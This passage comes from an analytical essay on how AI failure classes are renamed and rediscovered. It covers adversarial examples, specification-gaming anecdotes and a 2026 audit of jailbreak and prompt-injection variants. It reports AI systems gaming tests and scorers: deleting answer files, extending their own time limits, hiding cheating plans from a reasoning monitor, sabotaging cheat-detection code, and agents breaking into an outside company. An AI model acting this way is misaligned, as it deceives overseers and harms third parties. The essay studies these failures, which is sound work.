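where d measures how far apart the two inputs are and ε is the largest change allowed. The distance can be a number of words, a total difference in pixel brightness or some other measure that suits the material.

The PDF detectors in Biggio and colleagues' paper give each file a score g, which is positive for files they judge malicious and negative for those they judge legitimate. The attacker wants the most confident error within the limit:

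minimise g(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Szegedy's team asked for the smallest change that produces any error. If f(x) is the label that the model gives to x, Biggio and Roli write the problem as

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The two formulations are closely related. Let m(ε) be the lowest score an attacker can reach with a change no larger than ε. A looser limit allows everything that a tighter one does, so m(ε) never rises as ε grows. Biggio's formulation gives the value of m at a chosen limit, while Szegedy's gives the point at which m first drops below zero. Take an invented spam filter that blocks any email with a score of zero or more:

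| Most words the spammer may change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score the spammer can reach | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −4.0 |

The smallest successful change is three words. With a limit of ten words, the most confident error has a score of −4.0. If the filter's owner starts blocking everything with a score of −1 or more, the first email no longer gets through but the second still does. Biggio and colleagues said they looked for the most confident error because a defender can stop an attack that barely crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly.

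Biggio and Roli recommend looking for the smallest change that causes an error when studying how sensitive a model is, and for the most confident error within a set limit on the change when testing its security. The security tester repeats the measurement at several limits and plots how performance falls as the attack gets stronger. A model that does better than another on unaltered inputs may do worse once the permitted change is large enough.

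### Who was first

The two discoveries are a clear example of what Merton called a multiple. Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, describes them as concurrent. He says that Biggio's team published earlier in 2013, and that his own first written record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012. He mentions no private record of Biggio's work from before 2013.

Someone compiling these papers could easily get their order wrong. The paper by Biggio's team appeared at a conference in 2013 but went onto the preprint server only in August 2017, so anyone relying on preprint dates would put it almost four years after Szegedy's. Biggio and Roli's timeline uses only the dates of peer-reviewed publications, which puts Szegedy's paper in 2014 and makes a gap of months look like a year.

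Biggio and Roli have an obvious interest in this question. Both co-wrote the 2013 paper, Biggio as first author, and one or both of them wrote or edited about a quarter of the 125 works they cite. They describe at least one detail too favourably. They say the 2013 paper reported the first adversarial examples on images of handwritten digits "against nonlinear learning algorithms", but according to the paper, the classifier in the digit experiment was linear. The nonlinear models that the team fooled detected PDF malware.

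Their larger claim doesn't depend on their word alone. They give the date as 2004, which credits Dalvi, Lowd and Meek rather than themselves. Goodfellow, whom they thank for comments on the timeline, says Biggio's team published first, which is good evidence because it goes against his own side's claim to priority. It is less certain who first showed that an adversarial example made for one model can fool another. Biggio and Roli say the 2013 paper did, at least for a substitute model of the same type trained on different data, while Goodfellow credits Szegedy's team.

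### The same attacks under other names

*Wild Patterns* also shows how many names the different fields use for attacks. Security researchers wrote about evasion attacks, and deep-learning researchers about adversarial examples. Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data. Biggio and Roli also count backdoor and trojaning attacks as poisoning. In these, an attacker corrupts a model so that it behaves normally until it receives a particular kind of input. People who study fingerprint and face recognition use "hill-climbing" for recovering someone's stored biometric data by querying the system, and Biggio and Roli treat this as another name for model inversion.

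They leave out another field, digital watermarking, and none of the works in their bibliography is about it. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) had pointed out the connection earlier the same year in *Fraternal Twins*. A digital watermark is a faint pattern hidden in an image or recording, for example to prove who owns it, and a program called a detector reports whether the pattern is there. In an oracle attack, someone with access to the detector alters the file until the detector no longer finds the watermark. A sensitivity attack is one type of oracle attack.

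| What the attacker does | Names, with the date of an early work |
|---|---|
| Alters an input so that a system misjudges it | Oracle attack (1997), sensitivity attack (1998), evasion attack (2004), adversarial example (2013) |
| Tampers with training data or with the model | Poisoning (2006), backdoor attack and trojaning attack (2017) |
| Recovers private data by querying a system | Hill-climbing (2010), model inversion (2015) |
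| Works out a hidden decision rule from a system's answers | Watermark estimation (1998), model extraction or model stealing (2005) |

The dates come from works that Biggio and Roli or Quiring and colleagues cite, and some of those works may not use the name. The table has twelve names in four rows. If each row is a single class, there are eight more names than classes, an inflation of eight.

A stricter count would keep some of these apart. A backdoor, for instance, is one kind of poisoning, and poisoning attacks meant only to cause as many errors as possible are another. Separating backdoors from other poisoning, and the watermarking attacks from their counterparts in machine learning, leaves seven classes and an inflation of five, so nearly half of the names are still surplus.

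### Carrying defences across

Quiring and colleagues argue that researchers on watermarking and on machine learning had been solving an identical problem without noticing one another. If t is the change an attacker makes, both groups had written down a version of

minimise d(t), subject to f(x + t) = y.

For a classifier, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and for a watermark detector it is the answer "no watermark". This is the smallest-change formulation again. Quiring and colleagues trace such attacks on watermarks back to 1997.

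The two groups had also invented some of the same defences. Both based decisions on random subsets of the input and tried more complicated decision boundaries. But only watermarking researchers had monitored the sequence of queries for signs of an attack. Machine-learning researchers had concentrated on attackers who know everything about a model, while watermarking researchers had spent years on attackers who can only send inputs and see the outputs.

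The comparison implies that a defence invented for one of the two systems should also protect the other. Quiring and colleagues tested this prediction in both directions.

First they took a defence from machine learning that combines an ordinary classifier with a second model that checks whether an input looks plausible. They built a watermark detector this way and attacked it with an established sensitivity attack, using 50 grayscale images. The detector gave random answers whenever an image looked implausible. When they set the plausibility threshold within a suitable range, the watermark survived and the attack visibly damaged the images. The attack succeeded again with a looser threshold, while a tighter one could cause the detector to reject legitimate images.

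In the other direction, they used a watermarking defence to protect decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of simple tests. The threat was model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs the tree from its answers. Their program measured the share of queries that fell close to a boundary between two answers and raised an alarm when it passed 30%. For honest users, the share never went above 20%. Across five datasets, the original attack recovered the whole tree without the defence and between 9% and 20% of its leaves (its final answers) with it.

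Quiring and colleagues then let the attacker adapt to the defence. The results varied a great deal:

| Dataset | Leaves recovered by the original attack, with the defence | Leaves recovered by the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | 9% | 100% |
| Carseats | 20% | 46% |
| College | 10% | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 20% | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 11% | 11% |

An adapted attacker who also had half of the training data could recover every leaf in all five datasets.

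The experiments support the claim that the two fields share a problem, but they don't prove it. The team tried only two transfers, which it chose because they looked promising. Watching for suspicious queries might also hinder anyone probing a system for any weakness. The identical equations and independently invented defences are better evidence, because nobody arranged them for the comparison.

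The one real difference is that a watermark's designer chooses the hidden pattern, so a detector need not learn anything from examples. The usual definition of an adversarial example requires a trained model and therefore excludes attacks on watermarks. A compiler who drops that requirement and counts any system that sorts inputs into classes must date adversarial examples to 1997 or earlier, instead of 2004. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justification, that other people overlooked the literature on spam, but they missed the literature on watermarking.

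### What was new in 2013

The papers of 2013 did more than repeat earlier work. Before then, the idea that nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion better than linear ones was becoming popular among specialists. Early in 2013 two of those specialists, Šrndić and Laskov, tested a PDF malware detector with the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of. In a passage that Biggio and Roli quote, they reported that it succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files against a nonlinear classifier. They had no rigorous explanation for such "surprising robustness", but suspected that the classifier's nonlinearity was the cause.

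The explanation was wrong. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was good enough to fool linear classifiers but had not been designed for nonlinear ones. Later that year, Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote the paper with Biggio and colleagues that fooled nonlinear detectors with a better attack. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits that paper with the first demonstration that nonlinear malware detectors can be vulnerable in this way. This was new knowledge about a known class of failure, and it surprised people who had worked on the subject for years.

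In its first version, even the better attack made neural networks seem "much more robust" than the other classifiers, because its search tended to get stuck. When the team changed what the attack was searching for, the networks failed much more often.

Szegedy's team found that invisible changes to pictures could fool even networks that performed very well on ordinary ones. A person checking a spam filter's work might notice a spammer's altered email because it looks odd when read closely, but nobody looking at these photographs would have known they had been altered. The same altered picture also often fooled networks with different designs or networks trained on other examples, so the error could not be a quirk of one model.

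Goodfellow says few people took an interest earlier because, until about 2013, machine-learning models made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that another way of producing one did not seem remarkable. Once models approached human performance on some standard tests, their failures on pictures that people recognise easily became puzzling. If he is right, the burst of papers after 2013 reflects the success of deep learning at least as much as the novelty of the failure.

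Under a broad mechanism rule, this class of failure was known by 2004, and Szegedy's team rediscovered it nine years later, apparently by accident, in a much more startling form. But the team made a first discovery if a narrow rule requires imperceptible changes and deep networks. A compiler who lists both "evasion attack, 2004" and "adversarial example, 2013" has to use the narrow rule throughout, and will then find it hard to explain why the PDF malware attacks of 2013 shouldn't have their own entry.

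### Defences and the attacker who adapts

Forgetting earlier work can have practical consequences. Researchers on deep networks had to learn for themselves that a system's resistance to an attack designed for something else does not predict how it will fare against an attack designed for it, a lesson Biggio and Roli draw from the case of Šrndić and Laskov.

Distillation, an early defence, made it hard for an attacker to get useful information from a model's gradient, but the attacker could build a substitute model and attack that instead. Biggio and Roli say their team had described essentially the same idea in 2013, when a substitute trained on only 100 files was enough to evade PDF detectors almost as reliably as full knowledge of them. Goodfellow describes the general problem, called gradient masking, in similar terms, saying that the defence hides the gradient without making the model's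 decisions more secure. Carlini and Wagner later showed that several other recent defences, proposed against the smallest successful changes, failed against high-confidence attacks.

Such defences can look convincing at first because of who moves first. Goodfellow observes that the defender usually wins if the attacker moves first, because the defender can train on the attacks, but that defending becomes extremely difficult if the defender moves first and the attacker can respond. He considers this the main reason the problem remained unsolved in 2018. A team that tests its defence only against last year's attacks has let the attacker move first, so its good results may be very weak evidence of how the defence will perform after release.

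Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, said in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that the field had by his count written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress". A standard test introduced in 2020 had made him optimistic because the best results until then had risen fairly steadily, but they levelled off over the next four years. He also demonstrated an attack on a defence that had appeared that year at a leading computer security conference. The protected model classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly, and its designers' own attack did not reduce its accuracy. After Carlini changed one character in the attack code, accuracy fell to 5%.

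That example suggests that lost memory does not explain everything. The defence had passed review at a security conference, where people could be expected to know that attackers adapt. Šrndić and Laskov, who also worked in security, had made a similar mistake in 2013. By the time of the talk, Carlini and others had written about fifty pages of advice on how to test such defences, so the knowledge was easy to find. The designers had apparently not tried seriously to break their own work.

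Carlini suggests that researchers may have set themselves too hard a task by assuming an attacker who has complete access to the model and can alter any pixel. Knowing the literature on spam filters would not have made that task easier, but it could have kept some researchers from believing they had already succeeded.

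## Specification gaming, seen early and collected late

Papers on attacks against spam filters were in print for years before deep learning researchers repeated part of that work. By contrast, many of the people who first saw specification gaming never published their observations. They worked in evolutionary computation, in which software breeds programs or designs over many generations. The researcher writes a *fitness function*, a formula that scores each candidate, and the software keeps copying the high scorers with small random changes.

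In 1994 Karl Sims used this method to breed simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk, so he scored them on average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how this produced tall, rigid creatures that got their speed by falling over. Some turned somersaults to travel further. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

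Three years later Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the problem to be hard, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The simulator could not store very large numbers and sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero, so a disastrous landing could get a perfect score.

Sims's and Feldt's cases are both specification gaming. Sims's measure mistakenly rewarded falling as well as walking, whereas Feldt's measure was reasonable but the simulator miscalculated it.

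According to Lehman and colleagues, experienced researchers in the field all know about such behaviour, yet it is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". That is too strong, since Feldt had published his case and they say elsewhere in the paper that some others were in print. They give three reasons why most were not. Many scientists think personal experiences such as surprise have no place in a paper. The mishap usually had nothing to do with the research question. And by convention a paper reports only the final, successful experiment. A researcher who noticed the loophole, closed it and ran the experiment again would therefore leave no record of it.

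### Three collections

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Most of these are not AI failures, so a count of failures that included all 32 would be too high. Of the paper's 27 entries with their own headings, only eleven come under its two categories for badly specified fitness functions and for software that exploited bugs. The others describe legitimate solutions that nobody expected and resemblances to biology. One is a table design, evolved on a computer in the 1990s, that somebody built and used for nearly two decades.

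The second collection appeared within weeks of the first, on 2 April 2018, when the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna published *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018). This master list merged several earlier lists, including the one by Lehman and colleagues. It started with 30 examples, and readers later sent in about 20 more. According to a comment on the forum copy, "recent attention" led to a number of new submissions, so some of the list's growth came from its own popularity.

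In November 2018 the website Mind Matters (2018) printed a selection from the list. It included the falling creatures of 1994 and Feldt's aircraft, along with a 2017 self-driving car that spun in circles and a 2018 robot arm that moved a whole table to get a block to the right place. Each entry had its year in brackets, so a careful reader could see that the examples spanned 24 years. But someone who noticed only that such stories were suddenly common could easily have concluded that AI systems had just begun to behave this way.

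The third collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is a sequel that presents 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, this time from all of machine learning. Lehman, Clune and Krakovna are among the co-authors, so the three collections are not independent. The team advertised for stories on social media and approached people who had told them one in person, for example over drinks at a conference. They count 16 of the 26 as newly documented.

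At least one of the 16 "newly documented" failures had already been published. CycleGAN, a system that was learning to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, stored details of the photograph in the map as a pattern too faint to see, which let it restore the picture without learning the intended translation. Chu and colleagues published this in 2017, and Krakovna's list already included it. Dharna and colleagues also count an anecdote as new if part of it was public and a researcher supplied further details. The rule is sensible for a collection of first-hand accounts, but it would mislead anyone who plotted all 16 as new failures in 2026.

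Stories can also change as people retell them. News reports in 2023 described OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as spontaneously hiring a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. Dharna and colleagues checked the testers' own report and found that the researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and operated the browser. The model did make up its own excuse, telling the worker it had a vision impairment. Both anecdote collections tried to check their stories with the people involved, which makes them better evidence than unchecked stories heard at conferences, though some of those people were recalling events from twenty years earlier.

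### Four dates for each case

A failure can have at least four dates: when it happened, when someone first wrote it down, when it entered a collection, and when someone gave it its present name. The last two are often the same, because adding a case to a list of specification gaming also gives it that name.

| Case | Happened | Earliest written account | Entered a collection | Got its present name |
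|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures fall over instead of walking | 1994 | 1994 | 2018 | 2018 |
| Feldt's aircraft brake exploits a number that is too large | 1997 | 1998 | 2018 | 2018 |
| A noughts-and-crosses program wins by crashing its opponents | 1997 | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 |
| OpenAI's boat collects points and never finishes the race | 2016 | 2016 | 2018 | 2018 |
| A robot arm moves the table instead of the block | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 |
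| StarCraft agents let enemies recover so they can attack again | By 2019 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| The AI Scientist extends its own time limit | 2024 | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 |

Some of the true dates may be earlier than those given here. An older account of the noughts-and-crosses program may exist, and the last two cases may have been added to Krakovna's list, which kept growing, before 2026.

The noughts-and-crosses program came from a class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas in 1997. Students' programs competed on an unlimited board, and this one won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Opposing programs ran out of memory when they expanded their stored board to include that square, and so they forfeited. The earliest account in the collections dates from 21 years after the class.

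The boat race is the best-known case. OpenAI trained an agent to play the game CoastRunners by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward was the game's score, which the researchers assumed would reflect progress towards the finish. But players also score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared, and its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. Dharna and colleagues point out that this behaviour depended on the course as well as the scoring rule. On a course without a lagoon, the same rule would probably not have led the agent to circle forever.

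Plotted by the date they entered a collection, the seven cases form a line that stays at zero until 2018, jumps to five in that year and reaches seven in 2026. Plotted by the date they happened, they reach one in 1994, three in 1997, four in 2016, five in 2018, six in 2019 and seven in 2024. The gap between the two lines at any date is the backlog of cases that have happened but are not yet in a collection. For any year,

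cases collected = cases that happened + fall in the backlog.

Five cases entered the record in 2018, but only one of them happened that year. The other four came from the backlog of earlier cases, as did both cases that entered in 2026. The 2018 burst shows when people started collecting cases, and it would have appeared even if no system had gamed its objective that year.

Seven hand-picked cases cannot show how large the backlog was across the field. They also do not show that researchers have become quicker to collect such failures, although the cases from the 1990s took over twenty years to reach a collection and the one from 2024 took two. The table includes only failures that have already been collected, so a failure from 2024 could appear in it only if it was collected quickly.

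Part of the rise after 2015 was probably real, because reinforcement learning became far more popular and more agents optimizing scores should produce more cases. But the rise was in cases rather than classes of failure. If specification gaming is one class, its discovery curve has a single step, in 1994 or earlier. A narrower rule might separate faults in the measure from faults in the simulator, but both classes would still date from Sims's experiments, because some of his swimming creatures gained impossible speed from errors in the simulated physics.

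An even older candidate comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built to invent its own problem-solving rules. Lenat reported in 1983 that one of these rules had earned a very high rating by listing itself as a contributor to discoveries that other rules had made. If this counts as specification gaming, the class is at least 35 years older than Krakovna's list.

### The same exploits in new systems

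Several of the later cases look like variants of earlier ones. After Sims, Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity. Some grew into tall towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and the creatures became long poles that tipped over and swung that block into the air. Dharna and colleagues note that reinforcement learning produced closely related exploits in two dimensions in 2019.

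Programs that write code have a similar history. GenProg, which uses artificial evolution to fix faulty software, was used to repair a program that sorted numbers. The tests checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate program deleted the files, after which every candidate got a perfect score. Years later, FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to write programs for mathematical problems, also tampered with a stored answer. It located the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match.

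The collections do not always agree about what counts as an exploit. In 2015, researchers were generating gaits for a six-legged robot, one for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought it could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but it turned over and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. Dharna and colleagues describe a humanoid that slid along on its hips in a similar experiment, call it an exploit like the six-legged robot's, and classify it as a weakness in the environment. A combined count of failures from the two collections would therefore include the humanoid but not the six-legged robot, though they did much the same thing.

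Dharna and colleagues also separate agents that exploit a bad measure from agents that exploit the environment, though the category sometimes depends on how the researchers fix the problem. In one experiment, agents learning to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II ran outside the area where the researchers' software controlled them, and the game's built-in computer player took over and won for them. The researchers changed the boundary, so the case counts as an environmental exploit. They say the same behaviour would have counted as reward hacking if they had instead penalised agents for leaving.

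Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, uses "negative side effect" for cases where a system does what people wanted but causes damage on the way, and reserves "reward hacking" for systems that score well without achieving the goal. *AI Finds A Way* includes an anecdote about a program that controlled the magnets of an experimental fusion reactor. The program held the hot gas stable, as intended, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put so much strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team never to do it again. By Lehman's definition this is a negative side effect, so it belongs in a different class from the boat race.

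### Older names for the wider pattern

The current names are recent. Evolutionary researchers spoke of misspecified fitness functions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, made "reward hacking" one of five standard problems in AI safety. Lehman then told evolutionary researchers that nearly all of them had already encountered reward hacking. This is an unusually clear record of two names for one class of failure, and it comes from someone who worked in the field that saw it first. Lehman and colleagues give "wire-heading" as another name for reward hacking, although some researchers use it only for a system that takes control of its own reward signal.

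Social scientists had described a similar pattern in people long before. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, published in 1975 by the management scholar Steven Kerr, includes the example of universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. This fits the boat race well, because OpenAI's researchers hoped for a finished race but rewarded points. It fits Feldt's aircraft poorly, because Feldt did reward the gentle braking he hoped for, but the simulator failed to measure it. Kerr's professors also know what the university hopes for, while the boat had no information about the researchers' hopes beyond the score.

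*Goodhart's law* is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed, also in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Dharna and colleagues apply the law to NetHack, a game in which players must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon. Hardly any program succeeds, so researchers usually train agents on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters indefinitely. The popular version even covers Feldt's aircraft, because the simulated force was accurate until the search pushed it to extremes. But Goodhart was writing about people and banks that change their behaviour in response to a policy, and a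 regularity can also break down without anyone exploiting it.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related observation in the 1970s. *Campbell's law* holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt both the indicator and the activity it is supposed to monitor. A school under pressure over test results, for example, may teach only what is on the test. The GenProg experiment comes close to this, since selecting programs for high scores led to the deletion of the answer files used to score them. But "corruption" suggests knowing distortion, and the deletion involved no knowledge of what the files were for.

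Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, go back further still. They compare the behaviour to that of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and to that of a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. These comparisons help explain the behaviour but are little help in dating it. If human cases count, the class is at least as old as the story of Midas, so no AI system could have added it to the record.

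For a record of AI failures, it seems better to limit specification gaming to cases that involve an automatic search for a high score, and to treat Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell as having described a broader pattern. The narrower class also calls for different remedies. An employer can explain the purpose of a target to staff, some of whom will try to serve it, but this remedy was not available for Sims's creatures, which could not understand an explanation of walking.

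### When the system can read the instructions

However, people can explain a task to a language model, which weakens that distinction. Dharna and colleagues find that language models still game their objectives, even though training on human writing might have been expected to make them understand what people meant and act accordingly. The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to carry out research projects, had two hours to finish each experiment. When one run took too long, the system edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. GenProg had similarly stayed within a limit on processor time by producing programs that slept forever and so used none.

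In some cases the language model makes the search better at finding loopholes. Klissarov and colleagues used a language model to judge what looked like progress in NetHack and rewarded agents accordingly. The software recorded their agents reaching the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, but the agents had stayed on the first level. They ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change their appearance at random, and the software recorded a success when a monster happened to look like the Oracle. Earlier methods had run in the same environment without finding this loophole. Dharna and colleagues call it a familiar kind of reward hacking by a more competent agent, which seems right. If no one has found a loophole in an environment, that may only be because previous agents were too weak to find one.

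A better argument for novelty is that recent models can reason in words about how someone will grade them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tests during training. It often wrote down its plan to cheat before carrying it out. In their comparison, a second model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. When the researchers penalised the model for stating such plans, it learned to hide them and went on cheating.

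Systems that could not reason in words have also behaved differently under test. Around 2001 Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that had sped up. The programs evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's inputs, so they passed and then multiplied quickly elsewhere. Dharna and colleagues compare this with a 2024 test in which the language model Claude 3 Opus had to find a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents. Claude found it and added that someone might have put it there as a test. Claude didn't exploit anything, whereas Ofria's programs defeated their test without any sign of understanding it.

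The reasoning does change how early gaming can appear. Sims's creatures and Ofria's programs needed many generations under the same faulty measure to exploit it. A model that can use information about how graders usually work may find a weakness on its first attempt at an unfamiliar task, so a team can no longer assume that it will see gaming develop gradually during training. A rule that classifies failures by broad mechanism would still put both cases in the same class, because in both the system scores well without doing what people wanted. Someone who wants to predict when gaming will appear has a good reason to separate them.

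The best candidate for a new class is gaming that spreads to other misconduct. Sims's creatures gamed their objective by falling over, but this led to no other misbehavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

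The same study has evidence that the spread is a separate failure. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it continued to cheat but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%, so the two probably have different mechanisms. The spread may not have been a first discovery either. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had trained models to write insecure code and found that the models gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects, which they called "emergent misalignment". MacDiarmid and colleagues use that name in their title, so a compiler can easily see that the two findings are connected. The class would then date from the earlier paper, with gaming as a newly found cause.

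Those results came from training that the researchers had designed to make cheating likely, so the 12% does not show how often ordinary models do this.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, the incident is closely related to specification gaming, though finding out how a scorer works is not yet the same as getting an undeserved score from it. The harm to an outside company was far more serious than anything in the anecdotes, but that doesn't show that the mechanism was new. Someone compiling a record of AI failures should probably list the incident as a new instance of a decades-old class. If agents working alone under the same conditions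 did not behave this way, the incident would be evidence of a new class, because the failure would then depend on how the agents influenced one another.

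## Jailbreak and prompt-injection variants published as new attacks

Some cases of specification gaming were not written down for more than twenty years. Researchers who attack language models publish quickly and usually name each attack, so a historian of these attacks has fewer lost cases to recover but far more names to sort out.

The largest attempt to sort these variants is an audit by Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks, released in May 2026. The number of claimed new attacks in their collection rises steeply from one half-year to the next, though some of that rise may come from how they counted.

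### From papers to categories

The team took 932 papers from a database run by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models. It considered only attacks on finished models, not tampering with training data. It used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the specific attacks in each paper and mark each one as the paper's own contribution or earlier work. The model found no suitable attacks in 69 papers and 6,366 mentions of attacks in the others.

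The team then merged different names for the same attack. Software matched known aliases and names that differed only in capitalization, and people compiled more than fifty lists of equivalent names by hand. The team's rules prevented attacks from being merged merely because they used the same general method or shared a name. This left 2,521 groups, each meant to represent a single attack under all its names.

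Gemini sorted most of the groups into narrow categories by comparing descriptions, because only about 5% had names that matched a category. The team discarded 161 groups that were not attacks or lay outside the study, and the rest fell into 401 categories. The full classification has 507 categories because team members added another 106 from the security literature or by working out what an attacker might try. No paper in the collection mentions these 106, one of which covers instructions hidden in calendar invitations. The first paper on one of them may be a real discovery, but it will not increase the number of categories.

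### What the merging removed

The 6,366 mentions fell into 2,521 groups, a reduction of 60.4%. Most mentions were not claims of discovery, so this figure does not measure the share of reported attacks that are duplicates. Only 1,173 mentions, or 18%, came from a paper that presented the attack as its own. A paper that proposes an attack usually compares it with older ones, and a paper on a defence tests it against several known attacks.

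If ten papers each introduce one new attack and compare it with the same four old ones, they contain 50 mentions of 14 distinct attacks. Counting each attack only once reduces the total by 72%, even though nobody has renamed or rediscovered anything.

The most frequently mentioned attack in the collection is GCG, an automated method for producing jailbreaks that dates from 2023. GCG appears in 376 papers and AutoDAN, another method, in 259. Merging the mentions of each method produces at least 16% of the whole reduction. Most of those papers presumably used a well-known attack for comparison.

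GCG also appears under 29 names and AutoDAN under 11. A program that counted attacks by name would record GCG as 29 attacks instead of one. Many of the 29 names are probably abbreviations and spelling variants that appear next to a citation of the original paper, in which case human readers are less likely to make this mistake.

The category built around GCG is better evidence of variants presented as new. Of its 67 groups, 27 are attacks that a paper claimed to have introduced. The team judged these different enough from GCG to keep separate but similar enough to put in the same category. The team also keeps GCG and the text it produces in separate groups, since one is a method and the other an attack. That makes sense in a catalogue, but it gives a historian two entries for what one paper introduced in 2023.

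Of the 33 false claims of novelty that the audit corrected, only five were rediscoveries that did not credit the earlier work. Fifteen were general terms that the program had mistaken for new attacks, nine were duplicates within a single paper, and four were different attacks with the same name. In 16 further cases, the reviewers confirmed that attacks sharing a name were distinct, so their checks found more cases of jingle, where different attacks share a name, than of rediscovery.

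Those checks were poorly suited to finding renamed attacks. They could show that two papers claimed the same attack only if the merging had already put both claims in one group, and an old attack with an unfamiliar name was likely to end up in a new group. The 1,133 groups that still count as new are therefore an upper bound on the number of new attacks.

### How many of the claims could be new categories

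The audit doesn't report how many of the 1,133 attacks were the first in their category, but its totals set a limit. Each category can have only one first attack. If N attacks claim to be new and occupy at most C categories, then at least

N − C

of them joined a category that already had a member. With N = 1,133 and C = 401, that is 732 attacks, or 65%. The true minimum may be slightly lower, because some of the groups that the team discarded had also claimed to be new. Even so, more than 60% of the attacks presented as new were variants by the standard of this classification.

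The actual share is probably higher. The calculation assumes that every occupied category began with one of the 1,133, but some must have begun with attacks that predate the collection or whose original papers are missing from it.

The categories may be too broad. Sixty of them hold ten or more techniques each, and the largest, for altered images, holds 126. The team recommends dividing each of the six categories with the most new attacks into four. Dividing all sixty this way would produce 581 occupied categories, and nearly half of the claims would still have to be variants.

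The categories are very narrow by other standards. Of the 316 for jailbreaking, 79 cover ways of deceiving or persuading a model and another 79 cover ways of disguising a request. Grouping attacks by the weakness they exploit would require far fewer categories. The team's own broader scheme has 24 cells, one for each combination of four attacker aims and six layers of defence that an attack may get around. The collected attacks fall into 19 of these cells.

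There are signs of real change at this broader level. Between late 2023 and early 2026, the share of attack groups aimed at getting forbidden output fell from 92% to 74%, while the share aimed at taking over a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%. This rise fits the spread of agents, which have more tools to take over. But the collection already included such attacks in 2023, so their growing share is not evidence of a new class.

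The sorting is less reliable for narrow categories than for broad ones. Two experts independently classified 115 attacks, and the team had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeat Gemini's classification of 200.

| Level of classification | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| 507 categories | 70.4% | 63.0% |
| 24 cells | 86.1% | 80.5% |

The experts agreed far more often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70 for the categories and 0.84 for the cells. In 29 of the 34 disagreements over categories, one expert accepted the program's choice and the other wanted a more specific one. These disagreements were about how finely to divide attacks, which determines whether a report describes a variant.

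The team also reports that 92% of a sample of Gemini's classifications were correct. That figure depends on how strict the judge is, because one of the two experts accepted 92% of the classifications and the other accepted 72%. Misclassified attacks affect the limit calculated above less, because it depends only on how many categories contain at least one attack.

### A novelty rate that depends on the comparisons

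Iyer and colleagues also calculate a novelty rate, the share of all attack mentions in which a paper claims the attack as its own. It fell from 26.9% in the second half of 2023 to around 18%, which they interpret as showing that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend their classification. The rate does not measure this, because a claimed attack raises it even if it belongs in a category that already contains many attacks, and every old attack that a paper uses for comparison lowers it.

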